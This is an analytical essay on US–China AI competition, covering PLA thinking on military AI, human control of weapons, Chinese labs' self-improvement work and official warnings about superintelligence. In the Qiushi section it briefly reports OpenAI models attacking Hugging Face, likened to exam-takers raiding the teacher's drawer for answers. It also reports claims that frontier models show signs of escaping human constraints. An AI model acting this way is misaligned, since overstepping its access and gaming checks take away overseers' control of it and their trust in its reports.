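The ministry's English text also includes a clause missing from the Chinese, that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control". The Chinese text says only that people should lead in military uses of AI. Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026) put the extra clause in its opening sentence. The difference is probably due to loose editing, since the ministry has made the same promise in Chinese elsewhere. In both versions, Jiang described what the Americans should not do and did not explain how the PLA uses AI.

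At a briefing on 30 July, a reporter asked Jiang about the view that China was gathering developing countries into a Chinese-led system of rules for military AI, partly to restrict American research. According to Xinhua, Jiang said China firmly opposed turning AI into a weapon and starting "a new arms race" in it. He talked about Xi's speech in Shanghai and China's role as a provider of public goods, rather than pointing out that WAICO covers only civilian AI.

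That same afternoon, Xi led a Politburo study session on modernising the armed forces. He called for more military use of "unmanned and intelligent technology" and said China should "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua. He added that combat effectiveness was always the test of modernisation. Chen Xi, another defence ministry spokesperson, repeated the line about an intelligent military system in August and linked it to making the PLA a world-class force, according to RT's *China acelerará la integración de la IA en sus Fuerzas Armadas* (2026).

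A government can arm itself and sincerely oppose an arms race, and most governments say they do both. But neither Jiang nor Xi indicated how much military AI would be enough for China, so other governments can't tell at what point its modernisation would become arms racing.

The ministry's tone also depends on the diplomatic calendar. On 24 September, when Xi was due to meet Trump, a reporter asked Jiang about American military use of AI in much the same terms as in March. According to Sina Finance's summary, Jiang answered that people should lead, that weapons should stay under human control and that international rules should apply. The summary does not mention the Terminator or hegemony. CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026) reports that Defence Minister Dong Jun had called for more dialogue as rivalry in AI grows a week earlier, at the Xiangshan Forum, Beijing's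 annual security conference.

### What the formal texts commit China to

China submitted its main paper on military AI to a UN conference on conventional weapons in December 2021. China asked all countries, especially major ones, to develop the technology prudently, keep weapons under human control and not seek absolute military advantage. The wording Jiang used in March 2026 therefore predates ChatGPT, and officials did not invent it to answer Amodei.

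Wu Qian, then the defence ministry's chief spokesperson, cited China's UN papers at a briefing on 30 November 2023. He said China opposed using an advantage in AI to endanger other countries' sovereignty and territorial security, and wanted agreed norms to prevent the misuse of AI weapons. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so the sovereignty principle, as Beijing reads it, would bar the United States from using superior AI to defend Taiwan but would not bar China from using AI against the island.

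"Human control" is also hard to define. A 2022 Chinese working paper on autonomous weapons comes closest, by listing five features of weapons that should be banned: they are lethal, operate without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately, and learn new functions beyond what people expected. On the usual reading, the ban would cover only weapons with all five features, which few armies would want to build. A drone that chose its own targets but could be stopped after launch would be allowed. In 2018, Beijing backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them.

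The State Council, China's cabinet, published a white paper on arms control in November 2025 that includes military AI among the new fields needing international rules. A white paper has more authority than a spokesperson's answer, and it sets out what Chinese diplomats should argue for. But it is a unilateral statement that doesn't limit the PLA's programmes or give outsiders a way to check them.

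China made its most concrete commitment jointly with the United States on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement does not cover the steps before that decision, so AI could still report an incoming missile or recommend targets. A president who acted within minutes on a false warning would still formally have been in control. The two leaders did not agree on any way to verify compliance, which would be difficult because each country would have to show a rival how its nuclear command works.

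China has a mixed record at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. It endorsed the general call to action at The Hague in February 2023, but declined to endorse the more detailed blueprint at Seoul in September 2024 and declined again at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. It also did not join the political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. None of these texts is legally binding, so Beijing would have risked little by signing.

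One reason may be that China prefers the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council and many friends in the General Assembly. Jiang asked in March for a UN-centred process. Or the PLA may not have wanted the more detailed provisions. Beijing has not explained itself fully enough for outsiders to choose between these explanations. The United States also declined the Spanish text, so that refusal does not set China apart.

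### What Chinese officers expect from AI

CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* describes how Chinese military writers divide modernisation into three overlapping phases. Mechanization gave the army engines and armour, informatization connected its forces through computers and networks, and intelligentization (智能化) adds AI. In a 2017 speech, Xi urged the PLA to speed up intelligentization. In 2022 he told it to develop "unmanned intelligent combat forces" faster, and the navy's newspaper ran a series to explain the idea to sailors. One article, Zhang Long's *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covered the technology's limits as well as its uses. The five-year plan for 2026–30, which China's legislature adopted the day after Jiang's Terminator remark, makes intelligentized warfare a military priority, according to Janes, a defence publisher.

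For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, drew on about 370 articles on military theory from the 2023 issues of PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper. The writers expected AI to change four things: knowledge of the battlefield, commanders' decisions, unmanned weapons, and "cognitive" operations, which try to influence what people think. They also worried about bad data, malfunction, loss of human control and unintended escalation.

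For the RAND report *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Wang, Lathrop and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers, most of them published after the American AI boom began. The Chinese writers wanted AI to improve the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, by linking sensors, weapons and commands more closely. They also wrote often about logistics. The RAND team concluded that many PLA decision-makers have begun to see that joining all this together will be hard and could give an enemy new weaknesses to exploit.

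Neither list includes a superhuman machine that wins a war by itself. In the official texts, Xi and Chen both said China would build its intelligent military system "gradually", which suggests that they don't have such a machine in mind either.

Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng (2026) explain how the process might unfold in *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, published in PLA Daily on 12 November. They describe three stages:

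1. The army adds AI to parts of its existing system, collects data, tests the technology and learns to trust it.
2. Once the use of AI passes a critical point, the army changes its command structure and the way it groups its forces, with fewer layers and some autonomous units.
3. The system begins to sense, decide and adapt on its own, while people set its rules and supervise it.

Sheng and his co-authors write that no advantage fixed before a war will last, because both sides' systems keep learning once the fighting starts. They expect the side that learns faster to grow stronger as the war continues and the other side to grow weaker. This process is slower than anything in *Situational Awareness*, but it could still end in a decisive advantage. Amodei also expects a lead to compound, but in the laboratory, while these officers expect it to compound on the battlefield through combat data.

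Other writers think the decisive advantage will come from acting faster. In an August PLA Daily article on military AI agents, Kong Rui, Chen Xiaoqian and Sun Penghao (2026) argue that machines will take over so much observation and planning that an advantage in time becomes the key to victory. Yuan (2026) reports that, in Chinese thinking on AI and nuclear weapons, AI offers an advantage to whoever moves first and a chance of "overtaking on a curve", a Chinese phrase for passing a leader when the technology changes direction. Anyone in Beijing who believes this has a reason to develop AI quickly, even if they don't believe in superintelligence.

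PLA Daily has also published a rival view that comes close to rebutting Aschenbrenner's comparison with the 1991 war in Iraq. *军规先于算法* ("military rules come before algorithms"), published on 1 October 2026, argues that technical superiority does not automatically become fighting power. It argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war through technology alone, because armies also had to change their organisation, tactics and command. On this view, a country with the best model in the world could still lose to one that had reorganised its forces around a weaker model.

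Chinese scholars also disagree about how AI will affect the nuclear balance. In 2020 Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, two academics in Beijing, argued that AI would make conventional forces more effective and cheaper but would leave nuclear deterrence between the great powers intact. They treated AI as a tool that processes data by clear rules, a reasonable description of much AI at the time but a poor one of today's agents. By 2025 Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, at universities in Shanghai, feared that American use of AI in conventional and nuclear forces could tempt a government to strike first.

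PLA Daily also discussed AGI directly in a January 2025 article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, available in English as *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. The Chinese term it uses for AGI is ambiguous. The article shows that officers are allowed to raise the subject in public, but the newspaper prints several pieces on military theory a week, so a single article is weak evidence of how many officers expect AGI soon.

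These are all signed articles in which officers argue with each other and instruct their juniors. They are better evidence of Chinese military thought than a spokesperson's answer to a foreign question, but they are not orders or war plans, which China keeps secret.

### How much control would people keep?

Chinese diplomats promise that weapons will always remain under human control, and PLA Daily usually agrees. Its 3 December 2026 article *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* holds that machines calculate faster but only people can grasp the nature of a war, make moral judgements and bear final responsibility. Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist who has followed this theme for the American defence site War on the Rocks, describes it in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026) as a promise that the newspaper "may no longer be able to keep".

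The November article by Sheng and his co-authors shows why. They expect people to move from approving each step ("in the loop") to supervising and intervening ("on the loop"), and perhaps eventually "outside the loop". Commanders would hand authority in advance to many small decision centres that act by fixed rules. Sheng and his co-authors insist that people would still write the rules and make the final ruling. They also want human checkpoints, and systems that pass a decision back to a person when the machine has low confidence in its answer.

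This may be a sensible way to run a fast war, but it stretches the diplomatic promise of human control. Most people would not say that an officer who wrote the rules last month controls a strike today. If the speed of machines decides battles, as Kong and his co-authors think, every human checkpoint takes time that an enemy might save by skipping it. They still ask for "a human in the loop", but do not say who should accept the delay. American planners have not solved this problem either.

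### The evidence on China's own programmes

Critics of Beijing's diplomatic language point to what the PLA is trying to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and found it seeking AI for command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. These requests are harder to dismiss than newspaper essays because they invite companies to do actual work. They do not show whether a company delivered, the product worked or any unit uses it. The PLA's most secret projects presumably never appear in public requests.

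The PLA also appears to use China's openly released models. In *Artificial Eyes*, the security company Recorded Future judged in 2025 that the PLA had "very likely" adopted DeepSeek's models soon after their release and was probably using them for intelligence. The judgement about intelligence use depends on a Chinese defence contractor's claim to have supplied such a system, and contractors have reason to exaggerate. Chinese military researchers have also adapted Llama, an American open model made by Meta. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* lists what Chinese military experts want from such systems, including autonomous mission planning and the ability to combine satellite data with intercepted messages.

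This gives some support to Anthropic's warning that abilities copied from American models could reach the Chinese military. But DeepSeek's and Meta's models are open, so the PLA's use of them does not prove that either company helped it.

Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that the public information is too patchy to measure how far AI has spread through the PLA. The same gap limits studies of Chinese ambitions for AGI. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence of a state-led effort to build AGI, but acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector. The public texts on AI in Chinese nuclear command contain principles and almost no facts.

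Some observers think the PLA's abilities fall further short of its rhetoric than its critics fear. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), from India's Takshashila Institution, argues that PLA officers often treat AI as a shortcut around missing combat experience. Faster software would not fix weak training or poor cooperation between services. The defence industry has problems too. *PLA Watch #18* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026) reports further purges in March 2026, which reached military research organisations. Indian and American analysts have their own reasons to look for faults in the PLA, but the RAND team also found the complaint about integration in the PLA's own journals.

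### The Chinese case that this is defence

Ding and Jiang make the defensive argument most fully. They say that Washington is putting AI into its weapons to preserve its military advantage and hegemony, and is making a nuclear crisis and an arms race more likely. They therefore argue for a single policy in which China builds up its own ability to fight with AI, so that it can defend itself if necessary, while promoting global rules and seeking common ground with the United States. Xi used similar language in July, when he spoke of defending China's "sovereignty, security and development interests".

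The argument has some factual support. American forces have used AI in recent wars, and *PLA Watch* noted a rise in Chinese military commentary on the subject that spring. In a PLA Daily interview on 29 July 2026, Zhang Shuangxi, a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, said the Pentagon's budget for unmanned and intelligent systems had passed $13 billion for 2026. He described China as level with the world's leaders in AI and ahead in some fields. He gave no comparable Chinese budget figure, so readers can't judge which country is responding to the other.

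The term "defensive" is also broad. According to the RAND study, the PLA's most ambitious goal is to match or exceed the American military by the middle of the century. Matching it could serve defence alone, but exceeding it would give China the kind of advantage that its diplomats ask others not to seek, although they could answer that only an "absolute" advantage breaks the principle. Beijing would also describe an operation against Taiwan as the defence of its own territory, while Taiwan would see it as an invasion.

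In May 2020, four years before Aschenbrenner's essays, PLA Daily (2020) described military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is safest for itself and both end up worse off. Its author wrote that major powers would risk using systems that were not yet reliable because none dared fall behind a rival, and that machines would shorten the time for decisions, tempting each side to strike first. In November 2026, Sheng and his co-authors still listed an arms race among the dangers and called for agreed red lines on military AI. They did not propose where to draw those lines or how China and the United States could verify each other's compliance.

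## Is China itself racing to build superhuman AI?

China's government wants to lead the world in AI, and the heads of several Chinese labs want to build AGI. There is much less evidence that Beijing is organising the kind of sprint towards superintelligence that Aschenbrenner feared. This matters because anyone who says American rhetoric makes China race harder first needs to know how far Beijing treats AI as a contest to be won. Outsiders can judge that from Beijing's goals and spending, its secrecy, and whether it accepts limits on its own work.

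### The government's plans

The State Council's 2017 plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, when its core AI industry should be worth over a trillion yuan. The plan steered research money towards basic theory, chips, language processing and other shared technologies. Beijing was therefore competing for AI leadership seven years before Amodei proposed his entente, but it probably did not have superhuman machines in mind. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that in 2017 readers could safely take Beijing's term 通用人工智能 to mean general-purpose AI.

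In August 2025 the State Council turned its focus to AI adoption with a policy called "AI Plus". The policy set targets of more than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Building AGI is not among its six areas, which are science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

The five-year plan for 2026–30 extends AI Plus. Yang Jianlei (2026) quotes its main passage in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an essay in the Party theory magazine Hongqi Wengao. The planners want to use China's plentiful data, complete industrial base and wide range of AI applications to bring about a "revolutionary leap" in productivity. But ChinaTalk points out that the plan also lists 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") separately from general-purpose large models. This makes the older, harmless reading of the term, as another name for those models,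 less plausible.

These documents set priorities but leave ministries, provinces and companies to find most of the money, so nobody can use them to work out how much Beijing spends on adoption and how much on AGI. The priorities also change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle since 2017 in which leaders favour growth or control depending on how strong they think China's technology and economy are.

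### The case that Beijing wants adoption more

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, argued to the columnist Ross Douthat that China is running several races at once. They spoke on a New York Times podcast, *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), released as Trump and Xi met in Beijing that May. Chinese companies want better models, but they also want cheaper ones, more users, and robots that work. China's labour force peaked more than a decade ago and young people don't want factory jobs, so officials who want to keep the factories need machines to do the work. They have good reason to care about AI that is useful now, whatever they think of superintelligence.

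Chan's best evidence concerns chips. Trump had relaxed the export controls enough for Nvidia to sell China the H200, a better chip than Chinese companies could legally buy before. According to Chan, the companies badly wanted it, but Beijing turned it down because it did not want to depend on American suppliers and wanted to help its own chipmakers. A government racing to build AGI, he reasons, would have bought every H200 it could before Washington tightened the controls again. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin's essay for the Asia Society, adds that remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggest Nvidia had not sold China any H200s.

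The refusal is stronger evidence than any speech, because it deprived Chinese labs of computing power they could have used. It suggests that Beijing expects a long contest, but it doesn't show that Beijing is indifferent to AGI. A government that expected AGI in ten years would also want chips that Washington couldn't cut off.

Chan also doubts that China has a secret "Manhattan Project" for AGI, because it would need so many chips and so much electricity that American intelligence would notice the construction. This argument seems right for a new site in the desert, but weaker for work inside the known data centres of companies such as Alibaba.

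The Party press mostly supports Chan. Yang calls AI a new kind of production tool, not a mysterious "digital life" or an all-powerful black box. Xinhua's commentary on Xi's July speech uses similar language and calls for AI to serve every industry and remain a trusted tool of humanity. But Yang also wants China to move from following to leading. He complains that it has been good at improving what others invented, while most of the core theory came from the West. Like Di Dongsheng, he sees industry as where China can win.

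Cheap open models are weaker evidence of what the government wants than they seem. Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, says the practice of releasing them grew out of competition between Chinese firms. Alibaba gave away its Qwen models to sell cloud services, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its work. The government may not even want the models to be open. In July 2026, when Tang Jie, founder of the lab Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), argued that openness makes AI more secure, Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*).

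Graylin compares the two countries to players in the "stag hunt", a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, while either can catch a hare alone. He says America is chasing the stag of superintelligence by itself while China collects hares by using AI in factories, hospitals and schools. The comparison is flawed because an American lab might well build superintelligence without Chinese help, leaving China with only the smaller gains from those uses.

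Douthat raised much the same point with Chan. He asked whether China would invade Taiwan, where most of the advanced chips come from, if AI systems started training their successors and a lag of three or six months became impossible to make up. Chan thought it would be too late, because the chips that mattered would already be running in American data centres, and Beijing would be "out of options". Putting adoption first is therefore sensible only if such a takeoff is unlikely or slow, and some of China's leading labs are now trying to start one.

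### What the labs say they are building

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI, which he guessed might be two, five or ten years away. Two years later, Chinese developers were openly discussing recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the systems used to build the next AI. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reported in June that they were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this area. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes a September report, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, in which researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies set out five stages for achieving it.

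Tang has described the most concrete result. His lab wanted to run a model called GLM-5.3-Flash on Chinese chips. An AI agent based on the larger GLM-5.3 did most of the engineering, and within two weeks the system was handling roughly three times as much work. The cluster had 100,000 chips, according to the headline of *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026), a report by The Paper (澎湃新闻). Tang said the speed-up was not the real breakthrough. Yicai reports that his team had built layers of automatic checks that gave the agent feedback on whether each change worked. Every task the agent completes that way can become training material for its successor.

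Tang said full self-improvement was still a long way off, and this example is modest, since the agent made a model faster but not more intelligent. But he said a loop was already running in which the model improves the system and the system serves the model. By November he was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI while warning that it creates new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026). Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". Both remarks come from a survey of Chinese opinion in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

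The same survey gives the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take seriously the prospect of AI that matches people (AGI) but not yet AI that far surpasses them (artificial superintelligence, or ASI). That may well be what they believe, but a lab could still start a self-improving loop in the hope of reaching AGI and end up with ASI.

Some Chinese researchers see adoption as a route to AGI rather than an alternative to it. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes developers in that city who expect AGI to emerge from use. They plan for AI to learn from the whole range of human activity in a real city, which they consider better material than unreliable internet text. They expect the system to improve as people use it, which would lead people to use it more. On this view, an official who puts AI into every factory is also working towards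 AGI, whether or not he means to. ChinaTalk likewise finds that Chinese scientists tend not to share Silicon Valley's vision of AGI arriving rapidly through software that writes software. The Wire China calls it a misconception that Beijing's interest in adoption means China isn't pursuing AGI.

Chan agreed with Douthat's suggestion that people at DeepSeek might believe in superintelligence more strongly than officials in Beijing do. This gap matters less in China than it would in America because the Party can pressure a company whenever it chooses. Graylin thinks Chinese labs compete with each other far more than they coordinate, but he notes that the government has pushed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. If the leadership came to share the labs' beliefs, it could build on their work and on the influence it already has over them.

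### How close are Chinese models to the frontier?

In May 2026 Chan estimated that the best Chinese models were three to nine months behind the best American ones. Graylin's estimate that year was only two or three months, down from 12–14 months. Both estimates compare released models and don't account for what American labs are using in private.

Chinese companies released strong models that summer. In a 23 September essay for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club, Zhou Li reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 fourth of 189 models, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion at a time, which helps keep it cheap. DeepSeek followed in August with V4 Pro, which came close to the best closed models on software engineering tests. Zhou also highlights Zhipu's GLM-5.3. All three models are free to download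 and cost a small fraction as much to use as comparable American models.

Zhou picked results favorable to China. He used GPT-5.6 for comparison, although OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. By December the best Chinese models were still some months behind. Some of their progress also depended on distillation, which means training on the outputs of a rival's model. A lab can stay close behind a rival this way and still be unable to overtake it.

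Zhou writes that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding weaknesses in software, beating Anthropic's Mythos 5. This result deserves more attention than the rankings because Anthropic had kept an earlier Mythos from the public in April for being so good at this kind of work, while Zhipu let anyone download GLM-5.3. A single test doesn't show that the two models are equally dangerous. But if Chinese models are a few months behind, the world has only that long to prepare, and anyone who downloads a Chinese model can keep it.

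None of this establishes what Beijing wants, because a company needs a very good model whether it hopes to put AI in every factory or build a superintelligence. Zhou describes a broader race than one to build a single machine. He writes that whoever holds the initiative in AI will have the edge in international competition because AI raises productivity across the whole economy, and he doesn't mention superintelligence among the stakes.

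### The Qiushi essay

The most striking official text on superhuman AI is Qing Yuan's (2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("how to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published in the Party journal Qiushi on 16 November 2026. Most of the essay covers familiar subjects, such as fake recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and the shortage of computing power in developing countries. But at the end of a paragraph on cross-border risks, Qing warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion," Qing writes, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

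The Chinese phrase 智能爆发 is looser than the English "intelligence explosion". Some Chinese readers take it to mean an "intelligence burst", a period of rapid progress that need not involve AI building AI. The stronger reading, in which AI does build AI, fits the rest of the essay better, since Qing says elsewhere that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution and that older assessment methods can't predict what they will be able to do.

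Qing then lists four weaknesses in how the world governs AI: it is slow, fragmented, badly enforced and undermined by geopolitics. Qing blames "certain countries" (个别国家) for the geopolitical problems, saying they have treated AI as a security matter, repeatedly imposed export controls and bypassed the UN to form exclusive clubs. Qing clearly means the United States, though the essay does not name it. Qing argues that this has destroyed trust, so governments can't make progress on military AI or assess risks together.

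There is some truth in that, but Qing's remedies do not match the danger. The essay calls for better tools to detect risks, for AI to remain under human control, and for "red lines", but doesn't say where those lines are. It wants industry to have room to experiment and never proposes that anyone slow down. Because trust is low, Qing suggests that governments begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That is a reasonable way for rivals to get used to working together, but an odd first step for someone who thinks machines are already slipping out of control.

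Matt Sheehan of Carnegie calls the essay's language the strongest on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others read the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The byline supports this more cautious reading, since Qing Yuan may be a pen name and Qiushi gives no post or institution for the writer. Several of the remedies, including warning systems for AI risks and help for the Global South, closely follow Xinhua's report of Xi's speech in Shanghai, but the sentence about human survival goes well beyond that report. The leadership evidently lets the Party's main journal print such a warning but has not adopted it as its own.

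The essay had forerunners. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), published on Qiushi's website, compared them to exam candidates who climb out of the room and search the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong treated loss of control as a real risk and explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the planet into paper clips, but concluded that humanity must on no account refuse to develop AI. Zhong faulted Europe for regulating too much and America for caring too little about safety, and did not ask whether a Chinese model might behave as OpenAI's had.

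Official media have published the case for going slower, but attributed it to a scientist. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, discussed superintelligence in a People's Daily interview in January 2026. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran excerpts in English under the heading "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily the paper's. According to Guancha, Zeng told a forum in Beijing in July that the risk of AI replacing humanity and causing its extinction had always existed. The Qiushi essay adopted much of this alarm but left out the advice to go slower.

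Diplomacy may have influenced the essay's timing. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen three days after it appeared and said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's brief account of the meeting gave few details. An article that took the danger seriously and blamed Washington for the lack of cooperation would have suited Beijing at the time, but nobody has shown that this is why Qiushi ran it.

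Fear of superintelligence could also lead China to race rather than hold back. Aschenbrenner believed in the intelligence explosion, was frightened by it, and concluded that America had to build superintelligence first. A Chinese leader who came to share his beliefs might conclude the same about China.

### Slow diffusion or rapid self-improvement?

Jeffrey Ding, who compared Anthropic's May 2026 paper to religious faith, thinks the race to build the best model matters much less than either side supposes. In his ChinAI newsletter, he criticises Anthropic's claim that a government with a new AI capability could deploy it "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, eventually change most of an economy. They spread slowly because organisations have to rearrange themselves before they gain much. Electricity changed armies mostly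 through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. On this account, a country becomes powerful by using a technology widely, and inventing it a few months before others helps little.

American military practice gives him some support. Graylin says it can take over 12 months to approve a model for sensitive national security work, and he cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old Claude model to prepare operations against Iran.

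Ding's argument seems to support AI Plus, but he thinks China is bad at the widespread adoption the policy calls for. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has giant cloud companies, and he finds that its armed forces and civilian industry share technology less efficiently than America's do. Chan and Graylin count adoption among China's strengths, pointing to delivery robots, widely used chatbots and more than half the world's new industrial robots. Both accounts can be accurate, since a country can have many robots and chatbots while most of its firms still use old software. But if Ding is right, Beijing is correct to focus on adoption but starts behind the United States.

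The strongest reply is that AI, unlike electricity, may be able to redesign itself. If AI improves its own successors, a lead of a few months might grow before anyone catches up, and the new systems might do much of the restructuring that used to take organisations decades. Ding concedes that self-improvement could make AI different from earlier technologies, but he points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's sloppy work, and they had to change their own jobs to designing tasks and checks for it. He argues that if a team of three needed that much adjustment, a whole economy or army will need years. One of his readers objected that this barely engages with the possibility that AI will improve massively in a short time.

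The reader has a point, because Ding's example shows how a team coped with the AI available at the time, and a better model would take over work like the Friday cleaning. Tang's result at Zhipu also challenges Ding's argument. Moving a model onto unfamiliar chips is the kind of slow diffusion work that Ding says holds countries back, and an AI agent did most of it in two weeks. But the agent worked on its maker's own computers, where it could use automatic tests to check immediately whether it had succeeded. Hospitals and armies have few such tests, and someone there still has to decide whether to trust the AI.

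## Has American rhetoric made Beijing race harder?

American rhetoric has probably made Beijing race a little harder, but export controls and China's own plans have mattered much more. The effect of rhetoric is hard to separate from the effect of policy because officials in Washington often announce an aim and act on it within weeks. The best-documented case is a cabinet secretary's boast about chips in July 2025, which seems to have sped up a Chinese policy that was already ten months old.

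### How words could feed a race

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind. Both can end up less safe even if neither wanted a fight. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950, and Robert Jervis later argued that it is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI easily meets the second condition, because a data centre looks the same from a satellite whether its models are designing medicines or planning cyberattacks. A government judging a rival's programme therefore has to rely partly on the rival's stated aims.

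If Americans had said nothing about the purpose of chip controls, for example, a Chinese official could have taken them for a narrow attempt to keep American processors out of Chinese weapons. Amodei's entente essay presents them as one step in a plan to gain military superiority and isolate countries that refuse the coalition's terms. Amodei does not speak for the US government, but Jake Sullivan did in 2022, when he said America should keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as chips.

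American rhetoric can also change who wins arguments inside China. An official who wants more money for domestic chips can quote an American who wants China to stay behind, which makes colleagues who would rather buy from Nvidia look naive. The same rhetoric makes it harder to propose safety limits, because going slower sounds foolish when the other side has said it intends to win. The Chinese participant at the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai was complaining about this.

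A security dilemma, in the strict sense, requires two governments that mainly want to be safe. If Beijing wants to lead in AI whatever Washington does, there is no misunderstanding that gentler American language could clear up.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

In *The Hopium Wars: The AGI Entente Delusion* (October 2024), Max Tegmark argued that Amodei's strategy would provoke the race it was meant to win. He read Amodei's phrase "scaling quickly" as a euphemism for racing to build AGI. He wrote that the West adopting this strategy "virtually guarantees that China will too", and that both sides will then cut corners on safety.

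Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, building it before China does would not protect anyone.

He proposed that each country set safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft, and let companies sell any controllable tool that met them. AGI would have to wait until its makers could quantify the risk and show that it was low enough. Washington and Beijing could begin without trusting each other, and he expected them to press other countries to follow later. One reader doubted that such standards could survive competition, since it was unclear whether even o1-preview, then OpenAI's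 newest model, would pass them.

Supporters of the entente reply that Beijing would compete anyway, and they can point to its 2017 plan for AI leadership. They can also argue that provoking a rival matters less if you deny it the chips it needs to race, as Amodei proposes. Another of Tegmark's readers asked him what he would advise if China's leaders clearly wanted AGI as fast as possible and had worse safety plans than America's. The reader thought America could then only try to reach AGI first, which is essentially the entente plan, or hope that Beijing changed course. But the reader didn't think the evidence showed that this was the situation, and wanted Washington to try in good faith for an agreement first.

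A reader posting as Noosphere89 thought the main disagreement was whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone else in the discussion expressed the relation between the two as a formula:

P(permanent authoritarianism) = P(permanent authoritarianism, if people keep control of AI) × P(people keep control of AI)

The formula assumes nobody can run a permanent dictatorship with machines they don't control. Someone who thinks people have a 10% chance of keeping control therefore can't put the chance of permanent authoritarianism above 10%, however little they trust Beijing. Someone who thinks control is 90% likely could reasonably fear a Chinese victory more than losing control of the machines. Tegmark is closer to the first position and Amodei to the second, so they could agree about China and still disagree about whether to race it.

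Tegmark answered that even a person who fears dictatorship more should not build AGI without a convincing plan to control it. He added that Chinese leaders seemed, if anything, more worried about extinction than Western leaders. Noosphere89 found the evidence for this fairly weak. The Qiushi essay of November 2026 lends Tegmark's claim some support, although Qing did not ask anyone to slow down.

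Two years later, "virtually guarantees" looks too strong. Washington has adopted parts of the entente strategy, and some Chinese labs say openly that they want AI that improves itself, but outside observers have found little sign of a state-led sprint to superintelligence.

The essayist Gwern also warned about the downsides of American racing, in a thread that Larks (2024) reposted as *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. A "fast follower" lets others find out what works and then copies it quickly. If China is a fast follower, American models should influence it more than American speeches do, because Chinese labs learn what is possible from each new model.

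### What each explanation predicts

Three causes could explain a more competitive Chinese posture, and each should leave a different pattern in the dates:

- If rhetoric is the main cause, Chinese measures should come soon after prominent American statements, and the people behind the measures should mention those statements.
- If export controls are the main cause, measures should follow new controls and concentrate on what Washington has restricted, mainly chips and the machines that make them.
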